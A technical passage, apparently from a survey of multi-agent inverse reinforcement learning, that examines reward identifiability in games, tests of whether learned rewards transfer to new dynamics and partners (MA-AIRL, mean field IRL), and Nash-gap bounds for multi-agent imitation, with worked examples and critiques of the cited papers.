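In the game with actions A and B, let the two features be "player 1 picks A" and "player 2 picks A". Player 1's behaviour gives the first feature a weight of 1, and player 2's behaviour gives the second a weight of −1. The rank is 2, so the answer is unique, and it is that each player wants to pick A and dislikes the other picking it. The method would return this answer even if the recordings came from two teammates, because it assumes a zero-sum game, which rules out the correct explanation.

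Knowing that a reward is the sum of one term for each player's action, $R(s,a,b) = R_A(s,a) + R_B(s,b)$, isn't enough to identify it up to additive constants, because the private, shared and zero-sum rewards all have this form. Freihaut and Ramponi state in the published version of their paper that such rewards are identifiable up to additive constants, but the derivation in the preprint also assumes a zero-sum game. In that case, the part of player 1's reward that can't be inferred from player 1's own behaviour can be inferred from player 2's.

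Liao and colleagues need to know the players' rationality in advance. Virk and colleagues estimate it together with the reward, again for zero-sum games with known features. They assume instead that the length of the vector $\theta$ is known. The weights and the temperature are then unique if the rank condition holds and the players do not choose uniformly at random. The errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ recordings.

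The recordings still determine only the ratio of $\theta$ to $\tau$. In one of Virk and colleagues' tests, the true $\theta$ has length 5 and the true temperature $\tau$ is 2. By their formula, a user who assumed a length of 1 would estimate a temperature of 0.4. The relative weights of the features would still be right, which is enough for many purposes.

Neither theorem guarantees that a discriminator will recover the correct reward. MA-AIRL's reward is a neural network, not a weighted sum of known features, and its training does not require the agents' rewards to sum to zero. The rank condition can still be useful before training because it depends only on the features and the players' policies. If a simple model with a few plausible features has several solutions, a more flexible network that includes this model has at least as many.

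### Rewards that predict how an agent will respond

Some uses do not require the true reward. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) consider a leader that commits to a policy and a follower that responds to it, such as rangers who fix a patrol and a poacher who reacts. The leader chooses its policy using the follower's learned reward, which is good enough if that policy does nearly as well against the real follower as the best possible policy. In the game with actions A and B, the private, shared and zero-sum rewards are equally good by this standard, because the follower responds to each leader policy in the same way under all three.

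Now suppose the follower earns 2.16 for choosing the same action as the leader and nothing otherwise. If the leader picks A 73.1 per cent of the time, A is worth $2.16\times(0.731-0.269) = 1$ more than B on average, so this follower also picks A 73.1 per cent of the time. If the leader always picked B, this follower would pick A only 10 per cent of the time, while one with a private reward would still pick A 73 per cent of the time. Recordings with the original leader cannot distinguish the two followers, but a leader that wants the follower to choose B needs to know which kind it has.

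Bergerault and colleagues prove that this can happen even with unlimited data. In some games, if the follower is observed against only a single fixed leader policy, no method can guarantee with probability above one half that the leader's loss will be below a certain positive amount. Their algorithm therefore keeps changing the leader's policy. After each response, it fits the follower's reward by maximum likelihood and chooses the leader policy whose response should be most informative. After $K$ responses, the leader's loss is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, and no method can improve on this rate in general.

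The guarantee covers two-player, single-move games. It assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the follower is entropy-regularised with known rationality. It also requires an initial phase whose length can grow exponentially with the follower's rationality and the size of its reward. In a simulated anti-poaching game with 50 random seeds, the method approximately matched or outperformed all the alternatives, including some that could observe players in equilibrium.

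The impossibility result matters for adversarial imitation, which usually learns from fixed recordings of one group of experts. The remedy is unavailable there because it requires experts who can still respond to new policies.

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues had earlier proposed a standard called player-agnostic rationality. It requires an agent's best return under the learned reward to be close to its best return under the true reward, whatever policies the others use. This is stricter than a user needs for predicting responses, because two rewards that lead to the same behaviour can give different best returns. Against a partner that always picks A, for example, the agent behaves identically under the private and shared rewards, but its best return is 1 with the private reward and 2 with the shared one. This contradicts their description of the standard as unaffected by changes to the reward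 that leave behaviour the same.

### Choices that narrow the ambiguity

The simplest choice is to restrict what each agent's reward can depend on. If it can depend only on the agent's own action, only the private explanation remains in the game with actions A and B. However, this assumes that the agents don't care about each other, so the user cannot present that as a finding.

Zhang and colleagues make rewards depend only on the state that an agent arrives in. They claim only that their rewards are compatible with the recordings, meaning that the recorded actions score higher than alternatives. How much this restriction rules out depends on what the state contains. For games such as the prisoner's dilemma, they suggest that the arrival state could record the joint action. In the game with actions A and B, all three explanations would then remain possible. The restriction may not exclude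 potential shaping either. If the state includes velocities as well as positions, a network can compute the agent's position one step earlier and so still represent a bonus for progress towards the landmark.

Knowing how the rewards are structured can help more, if that knowledge comes from outside the recordings. If we know that the two agents are a team with a common reward, their behaviour shows that each A is worth 1 to the team. Auctions are particularly favourable because the rules determine what a bidder gets for winning at each price, except for how much the item is worth to the bidder. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a rational bidder bids exactly what the item is worth to them. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues use auctions to study whether learned rewards can predict behaviour against bidders not seen in training.

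Recording an agent with several partners gives more equations for its reward without requiring assumptions about what the agents want. Each partner chooses its actions with different probabilities, so the agent's behaviour provides a new weighted average of the same payoffs. Two partners that pick A with different probabilities are enough to distinguish the follower that wants to match from the one that just likes A. If the partner has five actions, five sufficiently different partner policies in the same state are needed to work out how much better one of the agent's actions is than another against each of the partner's actions. This works only if the agent's reward and rationality stay the same and it has learned how each partner plays, since an agent that still expects its old partner will respond to that partner's action probabilities instead.

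Changing the environment can provide evidence about agents' rewards that changing their partners cannot. For example, a considerate driver and a selfish one may drive identically on separate roads. To find out whether two drivers care about each other's progress, it would help to record them on a road where one can let the other merge by giving up a few seconds.

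## Testing whether learned rewards transfer to new dynamics and new partners

A reward that fits the recorded demonstrations can still train bad policies in a new situation. Anyone with a simulator can test for this directly.

### The transfer test

The test has four steps:

1. Freeze each agent's learned reward. In MA-AIRL this is $g_i$ without the shaping term $h_i$, which training fitted to the old dynamics.
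2. Change either the dynamics, for example by putting a wall in front of the runner's landmark, or one of the agents, for example by bringing in a blocker that always guards the left landmark.
3. Train new policies from scratch on the frozen rewards, with several random seeds.
4. Score these policies on the true rewards, which played no part in the training.

The scores mean little without something to compare them with.

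| Policies to compare with | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| New policies trained on the true rewards in the changed game | How well the optimiser can do with correct rewards |
| New policies trained on the learned rewards in the original game | Whether the learned rewards can train a policy at all |
| The old imitation policies, carried over unchanged | Whether copying the old behaviour would have been enough |
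| New policies from repeating the whole imitation in the changed game | Whether a frozen reward beats going back to the recordings |

Let $J_{\text{learned}}$, $J_{\text{true}}$ and $J_{\text{old}}$ be an agent's average true return after training on the learned reward, after training on the true reward, and with the old policy. The fraction

$$\frac{J_{\text{learned}} - J_{\text{old}}}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{old}}}$$

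is 0 if the learned reward does no better than the old policy, and 1 if it does as well as the true reward. When the denominator is close to zero, the change was too small to test anything.

Transfer tests need a control in which a new policy is trained on the learned reward in the original game. If the reward cannot train a good policy there, as happened with MA-AIRL's centralised rewards in Cooperative Navigation, we can't learn anything about transfer from its failure in a new game. Fu and colleagues note that the reward at the end of adversarial training is often hard to optimise from scratch, because it fits the latest policy and no longer corrects the mistakes of earlier ones, which a new policy makes again. To reduce the problem, they also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations.

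With several agents, the result also depends on how they learn together. Even with perfect rewards, two people in the corridor may settle on the left in one run and on the right in the next, so the test needs several runs under both the learned and the true rewards. New dynamics can also change how an agent's partner behaves. If the runner takes a detour round a new wall, the blocker faces a runner that behaves differently from the recorded one. A separate test that retrains only one agent, against a fixed partner, is therefore useful. This is an ordinary single-agent problem, so any failure comes from that agent's reward or from the optimiser.

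Recordings of real drivers don't include the drivers' true rewards. To test the learned rewards, a user can set aside recordings from another road, train new policies on those rewards in a simulation of that road, and compare the policies' behaviour with the recordings.

### The transfer theorem for a single agent

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every transition rule in a given set. Their theorem concerns a true reward and a learned reward that both depend only on the state. If the learned reward produces the right policy in the training environment, and that environment is decomposable, then the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant and works under all dynamics. (The constant is harmless only if the agent cannot end an episode early.)

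An environment is decomposable if every pair of its states is linked. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

In the proof, two rewards that produce the same policy can differ by a shaping term, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. If both rewards depend only on the current state, this difference cannot depend on the action, so all the states the agent can reach next from a given state must have the same potential. The links between states extend this equality to every state, which makes the potential, and therefore the difference between the rewards, constant.

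Fu and colleagues also prove a converse, that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. Their example has three states. From S, action *a* leads to A and action *b* leads to B, and the agent then returns to S. The true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B. A reward of 1 for *a* and −1 for *b* leads to the same behaviour. But if the environment changes so that *a* leads to B, an agent trained on the second reward will keep taking *a* and end up in B. In a game, this can happen without any change to the physics, because another agent may control where *a* leads.

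Their experiments mostly support the theory. In a random environment with 16 states, a state-only reward led to optimal behaviour after the transition probabilities changed, while an action-dependent reward did little better than random play. They also trained a simulated four-legged ant to run, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. New policies trained on the state-only reward scored 130.3 on average, compared with 315.5 for the true reward and −58.8 for a GAIL policy carried over from the intact ant. The ant learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, which it could not have learned by copying. However, the learned reward scored only 0.51 on the scale above, so the paper's description of such behaviour as "optimal or near-optimal" is too generous here.

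Making the reward depend only on the state can also make imitation worse. On Half-Cheetah, the state-only version of AIRL scored 892 in the original environment, compared with 1,840 for the action-dependent version.

### Why the theorem does not carry over to games

MA-AIRL as published does not meet the theorem's first condition, because Yu and colleagues let each $g_i$ depend on the agent's action. A user can remove the action from the input, but then the state has to contain everything the true reward depends on, and the speaker's observations in Cooperative Communication do not.

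Randomness causes a less obvious problem. Fu and colleagues assume deterministic transitions in their proof that AIRL recovers the true reward, but not in their transfer theorem. That theorem needs a further condition, as a small game shows.

Suppose an agent can be at the centre, on the left or on the right. At every step it either goes to the centre or follows its partner, who goes left or right with equal probability. The agent's true reward is 1 at the centre and 0 elsewhere. A learned reward of 1 at the centre, 2 on the right and −2 on the left leads to the same behaviour, because following the partner still earns 0 on average. Both rewards depend only on the state, and all three states are linked because any of them can come next.

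If a new partner always goes right, an agent with rationality 1 and a discount factor close to 1 goes to the centre about 73 per cent of the time with the true reward. With the learned reward, it instead follows its partner about 73 per cent of the time.

The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that potentials with equal averages are equal, which is correct only if each action has a single outcome. With random transitions, the right condition is that only a constant potential has, within each state, the same average after every action. Randomly drawn transition probabilities nearly always satisfy it. Fu and colleagues' random environment, with 16 states and four actions, gives 48 equations for the potential's 16 values, which explains why the state-only reward worked there. In the three-state game, every state gives the same equation, so many potentials remain possible. A partner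 who randomises in the same way everywhere can therefore hide part of an agent's reward.

AIRL's discriminator would find the true reward in this particular game, because it sees where the agent ended up, and left and right are worth the same to the agent. In most games, though, its form causes another difficulty. When training converges on experts who act independently, $f_i$ equals the logarithm of agent $i$'s own action probability, whatever the other agents did. With a state-only $g_i$, this requires

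$$g_i(s) + \gamma\,h_i(s') - h_i(s) = \log \pi_{E,i}(a_i\mid s)$$

for every next state $s'$ that can follow $a_i$. Next states that differ only in the blocker's move must therefore have the same $h_i$. But the runner's prospects do depend on where the blocker went, so the true reward and the true state values do not satisfy the equation, even when the physics is deterministic. Fu and colleagues suggest reading $f$ as an estimate of the advantage from a single sample when transitions are random, but this does not guarantee that $g_i$ is the true reward.

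Decomposability can also fail. A state that includes velocity can reveal the agent's position at the previous step. All states that can follow a given state share this previous position, so states with different previous positions are never linked, and a state-only reward can include a bonus for progress. This bonus is harmless as long as the velocity accounts for all movement, but it can mislead an agent on a moving walkway.

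### A changed partner

The problem is easiest to see in a game with a single move. An agent chooses A or B while its partner chooses L or R. Action A earns the agent 4 if the partner plays L and 0 if the partner plays R. Action B earns 2 either way.

Suppose the recorded partner plays L and R equally often. Then A and B are both worth 2 on average, and an agent with rationality 1 chooses each half the time. A constant reward of 2 predicts the same behaviour. The table shows what happens when the agent learns to respond to a new partner under each reward.

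| Partner | Probability of A, true reward | Probability of A, constant reward | Average true reward after training on the true reward | Average true reward after training on the constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Always L | 0.881 | 0.5 | 3.76 | 3 |
| Always R | 0.119 | 0.5 | 1.76 | 1 |

MA-AIRL would learn a reward equivalent to the constant one, since its $f_i$ converges to $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ for both actions. More recordings with the same partner would not help. The new policy is identical to the old one, so the reward's transfer score is 0.

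Competitive games are especially prone to this problem. When a player randomises in a Nash equilibrium, the actions it uses are equally good against its opponent's strategy. Observing equilibrium play therefore doesn't reveal the differences between these actions, which the player needs to know to respond well to a weaker or more predictable opponent.

As explained earlier, recording the agent with a second partner can reveal what the first one hides. If this partner plays L 75 per cent of the time, A is worth 3 on average, and the agent chooses it with probability 0.731. Let $x$ be how much better A is than B when the partner plays L, and $y$ the same difference when the partner plays R. The two partners give

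$$0.5x + 0.5y = 0,\qquad 0.75x + 0.25y = 1,$$

so $x = 2$ and $y = -2$, as in the true game.

### Evidence from games with a few agents

Yu and colleagues reported correlations between the learned and true rewards but did not train new policies on the learned rewards. Jeon and colleagues did train new policies this way, but only in the original game, so their experiment is the control from the table of comparisons and does not test transfer.

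Song and colleagues had learners imitate experts on different terrain, in a task where several two-legged walkers carry a plank together. The walkers failed in 39.8 per cent of trials with behaviour cloning and 26.2 per cent with MAGAIL. This shows that an adversarial learner can adapt recorded behaviour by practising on the new terrain, which a cloned policy cannot do.

But the discriminator also trained on the new terrain, so the experiment repeated the imitation in the changed game. It would have tested reward transfer if Song and colleagues had trained the discriminator on the old terrain, frozen it, and used it as the reward for new walkers on the new terrain. As explained earlier, a fully trained MAGAIL discriminator would probably have been little use for this.

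None of these three experiments tests whether rewards learned for a few distinct agents, such as the runner and the blocker, transfer to new dynamics or new partners. The closest evidence comes from research on very large populations of agents.

### Mean field games

A mean field game replaces the many other agents with a single distribution. All agents share the same states, actions and reward function, and there are so many of them that no individual affects the whole. The mean field $\mu_t(s)$ is the share of the population in state $s$ at time $t$. An agent's reward, $r(s,a,\mu_t)$, and its transitions, $P(s'\mid s,a,\mu_t)$, depend on the others only through this distribution. If everyone follows the policy $\pi_t$, the population changes according to

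$$\mu_{t+1}(s') = \sum_s \mu_t(s)\sum_a \pi_t(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,\mu_t).$$

A mean field Nash equilibrium is a policy and a sequence of mean fields such that the policy is a best response to the mean fields, and the mean fields are what results when everyone follows the policy. In the entropy-regularised version, agents maximise their reward plus the entropy of their policy, so they sometimes choose actions that earn less reward. Each sequence of mean fields then has exactly one best response. The equilibrium is also unique if the weight on entropy is large enough relative to the rewards.

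In such a game, an agent's partner is the whole population, whose behaviour can make the agent's reward impossible to identify, just as a single partner's can. In Left-Right, a standard test task, each agent receives a penalty equal to the share of the population on its side. In equilibrium the population splits evenly, so the penalty is 0.5 on both sides. Recordings of this equilibrium are therefore consistent with both a penalty for crowding and a fixed penalty of 0.5 everywhere. If 90 per cent of a new population stayed on the left, an agent penalised for crowding would choose the right 69 per cent of the time, while one with a fixed penalty would still choose it half the time.

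### Mean Field IRL under new dynamics

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, introduced Mean Field IRL, which does not use a discriminator. It estimates the mean fields $\mu^E$ by counting how many recorded agents are in each state. It then looks for a reward under which the recorded policy $\pi^E$ does as well as possible compared with the best response to that crowd:

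$$\max_r\;\Big[J(\mu^E,\pi^E) - \max_\pi J(\mu^E,\pi)\Big].$$

The expression reaches its maximum of zero under both the true reward and a reward that is zero everywhere. The paper's theorem shows only that the true reward is a solution, not that the method will recover it.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on five small tasks and then changed the dynamics of each:

- **Investment:** firms pay to improve the quality of their products. The average quality above which further improvement becomes harder rises from 4 to 5.
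- **Malware:** computer owners pay to remove infections, which now get worse faster.
- **Virus:** people choose between going out and staying apart, and the virus becomes less infectious.
- **Rock-Paper-Scissors** and **Left-Right:** a fifth of all moves now have a random result.

For each changed task, they solved for the behaviour of the whole population under the true reward and again under the learned one. This test is demanding because a wrong reward changes the population's behaviour, which in turn changes what each agent should do. They measured the difference between the two policies by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over all states and time steps. On the investment task, Mean Field IRL's deviation was 0.31, compared with 1.13 for an older method that treats the population as a single decision-maker. On Rock-Paper-Scissors, the two methods were much closer, at 7.09 and 7.55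 respectively.

But the solutions they compared were social optima, in which everyone follows the policy that maximises the average reward, and selfish agents need not behave that way. In the investment task, each point of quality earns a firm 0.03 per step but lowers the average firm's reward by 0.2 through competition. The social optimum is therefore for nobody to invest, so the threshold makes no difference and a planner's old policy would still be optimal after the change. Left-Right has a similar weakness, because its new randomness affects both sides equally and the even split remains optimal. In both tasks, a reward can pass the test without helping anyone adapt to the new dynamics.

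### MF-AIRL under new dynamics

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, combine AIRL with the entropy-regularised equilibrium. Their method, MF-AIRL, adds the mean field as an input to $f$ in AIRL's discriminator. It takes the mean fields from the recordings, which breaks the circle in which the reward determines the policy, the policy determines the crowd and the crowd determines the reward. But the recordings then provide evidence about the reward only for the crowds that occur in them.

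Chen and colleagues tested MF-AIRL under changed dynamics on the same five tasks. They calculated the new equilibrium under the true reward, kept its population fixed, and computed one agent's best response to this population under the learned reward. The test therefore measures whether a single agent with the learned reward would fit into the new population, not whether a whole population of such agents would reach the right equilibrium. In this respect it resembles the fixed-partner test, except that the dynamics change along with the partners.

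| Task | Expert's return | MF-AIRL's return | Mean Field IRL's return | MF-AIRL's policy deviation | Mean Field IRL's policy deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | −35.87 | −35.19 | −35.92 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Malware | −18.90 | −18.49 | −18.82 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Virus | −1.24 | −1.71 | −2.16 | 1.48 | 1.55 |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | 93.16 | 93.36 | 91.28 | 6.11 | 6.56 |
| Left-Right | −0.64 | −1.70 | −1.93 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

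MF-AIRL's policy is closer to the expert's on every task, although only slightly on Virus. The returns support the paper's claim of consistent superiority less clearly. The paper compares methods by how far their returns are from the expert's, and by that measure Mean Field IRL is closer on Investment and Malware. MF-AIRL's return is higher than the expert's on those two tasks, which is possible because the experts give up some reward for higher entropy.

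Chen and colleagues attribute the robustness partly to MF-AIRL's shaping term, which the other methods lack, but they did not test a version without it. The recordings also came from the kind of equilibrium that MF-AIRL assumes, whereas Mean Field IRL assumes experts never make mistakes. MF-AIRL was already closest to the experts before the dynamics changed, so its lead afterwards may reflect a better fit to the recordings rather than better transfer. They report no results for policies from the old dynamics run under the new ones, which would show how much the change mattered.

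On all five tasks, the policy deviations and spreads that the 2022 paper reports for Mean Field IRL under new dynamics are the same, after rounding, as those that the 2021 paper reports for MF-AIRL under unchanged dynamics with weak entropy regularisation. Two methods in different experiments would not produce the same ten numbers by chance, so at least one of the tables is probably mislabelled.

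The returns are also hard to interpret. In Left-Right, the average penalty is at least 0.5 per step, so the best possible return over 50 steps is −25, or about −20 with the discounting used in 2022. Yet the papers report expert returns of −0.64 and −0.52. These results should be reproduced before anyone relies on them, and the experiments are small enough to rerun on an ordinary computer.

Even correct figures would be weak evidence about the runner and the blocker. In a mean field game, no individual can change how the crowd behaves, and all agents have the same reward function. With two players, each one's choices affect what the other does next, so an error in one player's learned reward can also change the other player's behaviour.

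### New objectives instead of new dynamics

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies a different kind of transfer, across related tasks with different rewards. The method learns from recordings of several such tasks, without labels showing which task each recording comes from, and aims to infer the reward behind a single new trajectory.

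PEMMFIRL gives each task a hidden context variable $m$ with a limited number of values. It trains one network to estimate $m$ from a trajectory and, together with it, another to represent the reward $f(s,a,\mu,m)$. If training only matched the recorded behaviour, the reward network could ignore $m$ and learn one compromise reward for all tasks. The objective therefore also includes the mutual information between $m$ and the trajectories, which measures how much a trajectory reveals about its context. It is high only when different values of $m$ lead to recognisably different behaviour.

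Given a new trajectory, the first network estimates $m$, and the second then provides the reward without further training. This can work only if the new task resembles those in the recordings. The model also assumes that the transition rule is the same for every $m$, so it does not adapt to new dynamics in this way.

The paper's main practical example is taxi pricing, where drivers prefer different distances and destinations. Chen and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier mean field methods and increases drivers' average profit when applied to real passenger demand. But the model gives each value of $m$ its own game with its own population. Drivers who prefer long trips therefore respond only to each other, although in a real city they also compete for passengers with drivers who prefer short trips. If the mix of drivers changed, each group would face different competition,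 and a reward inferred from separate populations might no longer predict how drivers respond.

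## Testing the learned policies against an agent that deviates

Suppose a company trains a self-driving car in a simulator whose other cars follow learned policies. The new car learns to maximize its reward among these particular cars. If the simulated cars brake hard for anyone who swerves at them, the new car will learn to swerve, even if the recorded drivers would have held their lane. Learned policies can have such weaknesses even when they reproduce the recordings perfectly among themselves. Imitation scores do not reveal these weaknesses, and neither do scores against a cloned opponent, because it is not trained to exploit them.

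### The value gap and the Nash gap

Let $\pi_E$ be the experts' joint policy and $q$ the learned one. The value gap is the most that any agent loses when everybody plays the learned policies instead of the experts':

$$\text{ValueGap}(q) = \max_i\,\big[J_i(\pi_E) - J_i(q)\big].$$

The Nash gap is the most that any one agent could gain by deviating alone from the learned policies:

$$\text{NashGap}(q) = \max_i\,\Big[\max_{\pi_i'} J_i(\pi_i', q_{-i}) - J_i(q)\Big].$$

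It is zero exactly when the learned policies form a Nash equilibrium.

Either gap can be zero while the other is large. If the recorded hunters in the stag hunt choose stag and the learned hunters choose hare, the value gap is 2, because each hunter earns 1 instead of 3. The Nash gap is 0, because a hunter who switches to stag alone earns nothing. Imitation tends instead to produce a small value gap and a Nash gap of unknown size.

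Matching the experts' behaviour limits the value gap because an agent's return depends only on its reward and the occupancy measure. Let $\varepsilon_\rho$ be the sum of the absolute differences between the experts' and learned policies' occupancy measures, each scaled to sum to 1. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the value gap is at most $\varepsilon_\rho/(1-\gamma)$, as *Matching Multiple Experts* notes. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_\rho = 0.02$, no agent loses more than 0.2, compared with a largest possible loss of 20.

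The Nash gap contains the term $J_i(\pi_i', q_{-i})$, which depends on how the learned partners respond to somebody who is not playing along. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, split the gain from a deviation into three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}J_i(\pi_i',q_{-i}) - J_i(q) ={}& \big[J_i(\pi_i',q_{-i}) - J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{E,-i})\big]\\ &+ \big[J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{E,-i}) - J_i(\pi_E)\big] + \big[J_i(\pi_E) - J_i(q)\big].\end{aligned}$$

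The last bracket is at most the value gap. The middle bracket is what the agent would gain by deviating among the experts, which cannot be positive if the experts play an equilibrium. The remaining bracket is the difference between how the learned partners and the experts respond to the deviator. The recordings contain no deviator, so they don't show how the experts would respond to one.

This problem does not arise with a single agent. Tang and colleagues measure the regret gap, which is the most an agent could gain by deviating from the learned policies minus the most one could gain by deviating from the experts' policies. With one agent, the best achievable return is the same in both cases, so the regret gap equals the value gap. In a game, the runner's best achievable return depends on which blocker it faces.

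### When matching the experts is enough

As in the single-agent case, an occupancy measure over states and joint actions determines the joint policy only in the states that the policy visits. So if the experts play an equilibrium and visit every state, exactly matching their occupancy measure recovers their policies in every state, and the Nash gap is zero. *Matching Multiple Experts* proves this and shows what goes wrong if either condition fails.

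Learned policies that match only how often the experts visit each state can still have a large Nash gap, even if the experts visit every state. The paper's example is a cooperative game with three equally likely starting states and two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, for each of two agents. Both experts always choose $a_1$, spend a third of their time in each state and earn 2/3 per step on average. In the learned policies, agent 2 always chooses $a_2$ instead. The agents still spend a third of their time in each state, but both earn −1 at every step. Agent 2 could gain 5/3 per step by switching to $a_1$, so the Nash gap is at least $(5/3)/(1-\gamma)$, or about 16.7 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

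The value gap in this game is also 16.7, so ordinary evaluation on the true rewards would reveal the failure. The failure shows the risk of giving a discriminator only positions or other state variables when the rewards depend on actions.

### A deviation into an unrecorded state

Evaluation on the true rewards would not expose the other failure, in which the learned policies match the experts' states and actions exactly but the experts never visit some states. Tang and colleagues construct a two-agent game with a shared reward in which this happens as follows:

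1. The game starts in state $s_0$. The experts and the learned agents all choose $a_1$ there, which leads to a chain of states with a reward of 0. The two occupancy measures are identical, so the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything that occurs.
2. Agent 1 alone switches to $a_2$. The game moves to $s_1$, a state that never occurs in the recordings.
3. The experts would both choose $a_3$ in $s_1$, and then neither could gain by deviating. The learned agents have no example to follow, and in this game they both choose $a_1$.
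4. Agent 1 switches to $a_2$ again. Combined with agent 2's $a_1$, this leads to a chain of states that pay 1 at every step.

In a game of $H$ steps, agent 1 gains $H-2$, which is 48 in an episode of 50 steps. The experts' own policies offer no such gain. (The version of this game in *Matching Multiple Experts* also pays 1 in $s_1$. Agent 1 could then gain by deviating from the experts too, so their play would not be an equilibrium.)

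Because the agents share a reward, agent 2 also benefits from the deviation. The example therefore proves that exact matching can miss the equilibrium, but the deviation doesn't harm any agent. In a zero-sum game, the other player loses whatever the deviator gains.

*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) gives a zero-sum example with only three states. Player 2 first chooses between a state where both players earn 0 and one where they play a form of matching pennies that favours player 1. An expert player 2 never chooses matching pennies, so the recordings do not show how an expert player 1 would play it.

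For example, suppose player 1 wins 3 points from player 2 if their coins match and loses 1 to player 2 if they differ. (These payoffs are not from the paper.) An expert player 1 tosses a fair coin and wins 1 point per round on average, whatever player 2 does. A learned player 1 might always show heads, since nothing in training discourages it. Player 2 can then win 1 point per round by always showing tails, a strategy that would lose 1 point per round on average against the expert.

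### No method can fill the gap from recordings alone

No algorithm that learns only from recordings can solve this problem in every game. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Equilibria from Data* that for any such algorithm there is a zero-sum game in which its expected Nash gap is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. This is true even if the algorithm has unlimited recordings and knows the dynamics exactly.

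The three-state game in their second paper shows that recordings covering every state that a best response to the experts could reach can still be insufficient, however many there are. Their first paper had suggested that enough of them would solve the problem. Going to the matching-pennies state is a mistake against the experts, so no best response to them leads there, but an opponent gains by going there if the learner plays badly in that state. For any method that cannot query the experts, there is a game of this kind in which the expected Nash gap is at least $(H-1)/60$. The recordings therefore also have to cover states that an opponent of the experts would enter only by mistake.

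These theorems concern the worst case in finite games where knowing how to act in one state does not help in another. Neural policies, however, generalise between similar states, and experts with random starting positions or occasional mistakes visit many more states than the constructed experts do. How exploitable a learned runner or blocker is in practice has to be measured, and none of these works measures the Nash gap of MAGAIL or MA-AIRL.

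### Coverage and its price

A guarantee is possible if the recordings cover every state that a deviation could reach. Freihaut and colleagues measure coverage with a concentrability coefficient. Its strictest form, $C_{\max}$, ranges over every best response to any policy the learner might end up with, where that response is played against the real expert. It is the largest factor by which such a deviation makes any state more common than it is in the recordings.

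To guarantee a Nash gap of $\varepsilon$, behaviour cloning needs at most a number of recordings proportional to $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$. If a state takes up one in 1,000 recorded steps but half of all steps after a deviation, $C_{\max}$ is at least 500, and the guarantee requires at least 250,000 times as many recordings as when $C_{\max}$ is 1. Freihaut and colleagues prove in their second paper that, in the worst case, any method without expert queries needs at least a number of recordings proportional to $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$. No such method can therefore improve on cloning's dependence on $\varepsilon$, although a better one might reduce the dependence on $C_{\max}$.

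The bounds are too loose to help decide how many episodes to record. Suppose a zero-sum game has 25 states, five actions per player and $\gamma = 0.9$, and deviations make no state more common than it is in the recordings. The first paper's formula then requires about 15 billion recorded episodes to guarantee a Nash gap of at most 1 with 95 per cent confidence.

Tang and colleagues use a simpler condition, that the experts spend at least a share $\beta$ of their time in every state. Under this condition, the regret gap of both cloning and inverse reinforcement learning is at most proportional to $1/\beta$ times the imitation error, and examples show that neither bound can be improved. Adversarial methods practise in a simulator, which reduces the worst-case effect of an imitation error on the value gap from a multiple of $H^2$ to a multiple of $H$, because the learner sees where its own mistakes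 lead. This practice brings no comparable improvement in the regret gap, because the simulator does not show how the experts would have responded to a deviation.

The method MALICE removes the factor $1/\beta$ from the bound by giving more weight to recorded states that would become common if an agent deviated. But the new bound depends on the reweighted error, and when coverage is poor, reducing that error still takes many recordings because some rare states have large weights.

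### Asking the experts

Alternatively, the learner can ask the experts what they would do in states it chooses. Tang and colleagues' method BLADES tries every possible deviation and asks for the experts' actions in the resulting states. A deviation here is a rule that specifies, for each state and each recommended action, which action the agent actually takes. In a game with 25 states and five actions, an agent has about $10^{87}$ such deviations. Tang and colleagues present BLADES and MALICE as idealised algorithms and leave practical versions to future work.

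The two papers by Freihaut and colleagues replace this enumeration with reinforcement learning. MAIL-BRO assumes a best-response oracle, a program that returns the best deviation from the current policies, and queries the experts about the states that this deviation leads to. MURMAIL, which needs no oracle, trains an opponent to seek out states where the learned policy differs most from the expert's. The learner can then correct its largest errors without knowing which ones a real opponent would exploit.

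MAIL-WARM, from the second paper, explores the game before imitating the experts. It keeps one expert in the game and, for each state and time step, trains a policy for the other player to reach that state at that time. It then plays a random mixture of these policies against the expert, records the expert's actions, and clones them. It repeats the procedure with the roles swapped. The recordings cover all states that a deviating player can reach with more than a negligible probability.

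| Method | What it needs besides ordinary recordings | Growth of expert data with the target gap $\varepsilon$ | Extra data for half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Coverage of all states that deviations can reach | $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times |
| MAIL-BRO | Expert queries and a best-response oracle | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | 16 times |
| MURMAIL | Expert queries | $1/\varepsilon^8$ | 256 times |
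| MAIL-WARM | Expert queries | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times |

The last column omits large constants. MAIL-WARM's bound also grows with the seventh power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 128. The published count of expert queries appears to leave out the episodes that the expert plays during exploration, but their number grows only as $1/\varepsilon$, so including them would not change the rate.

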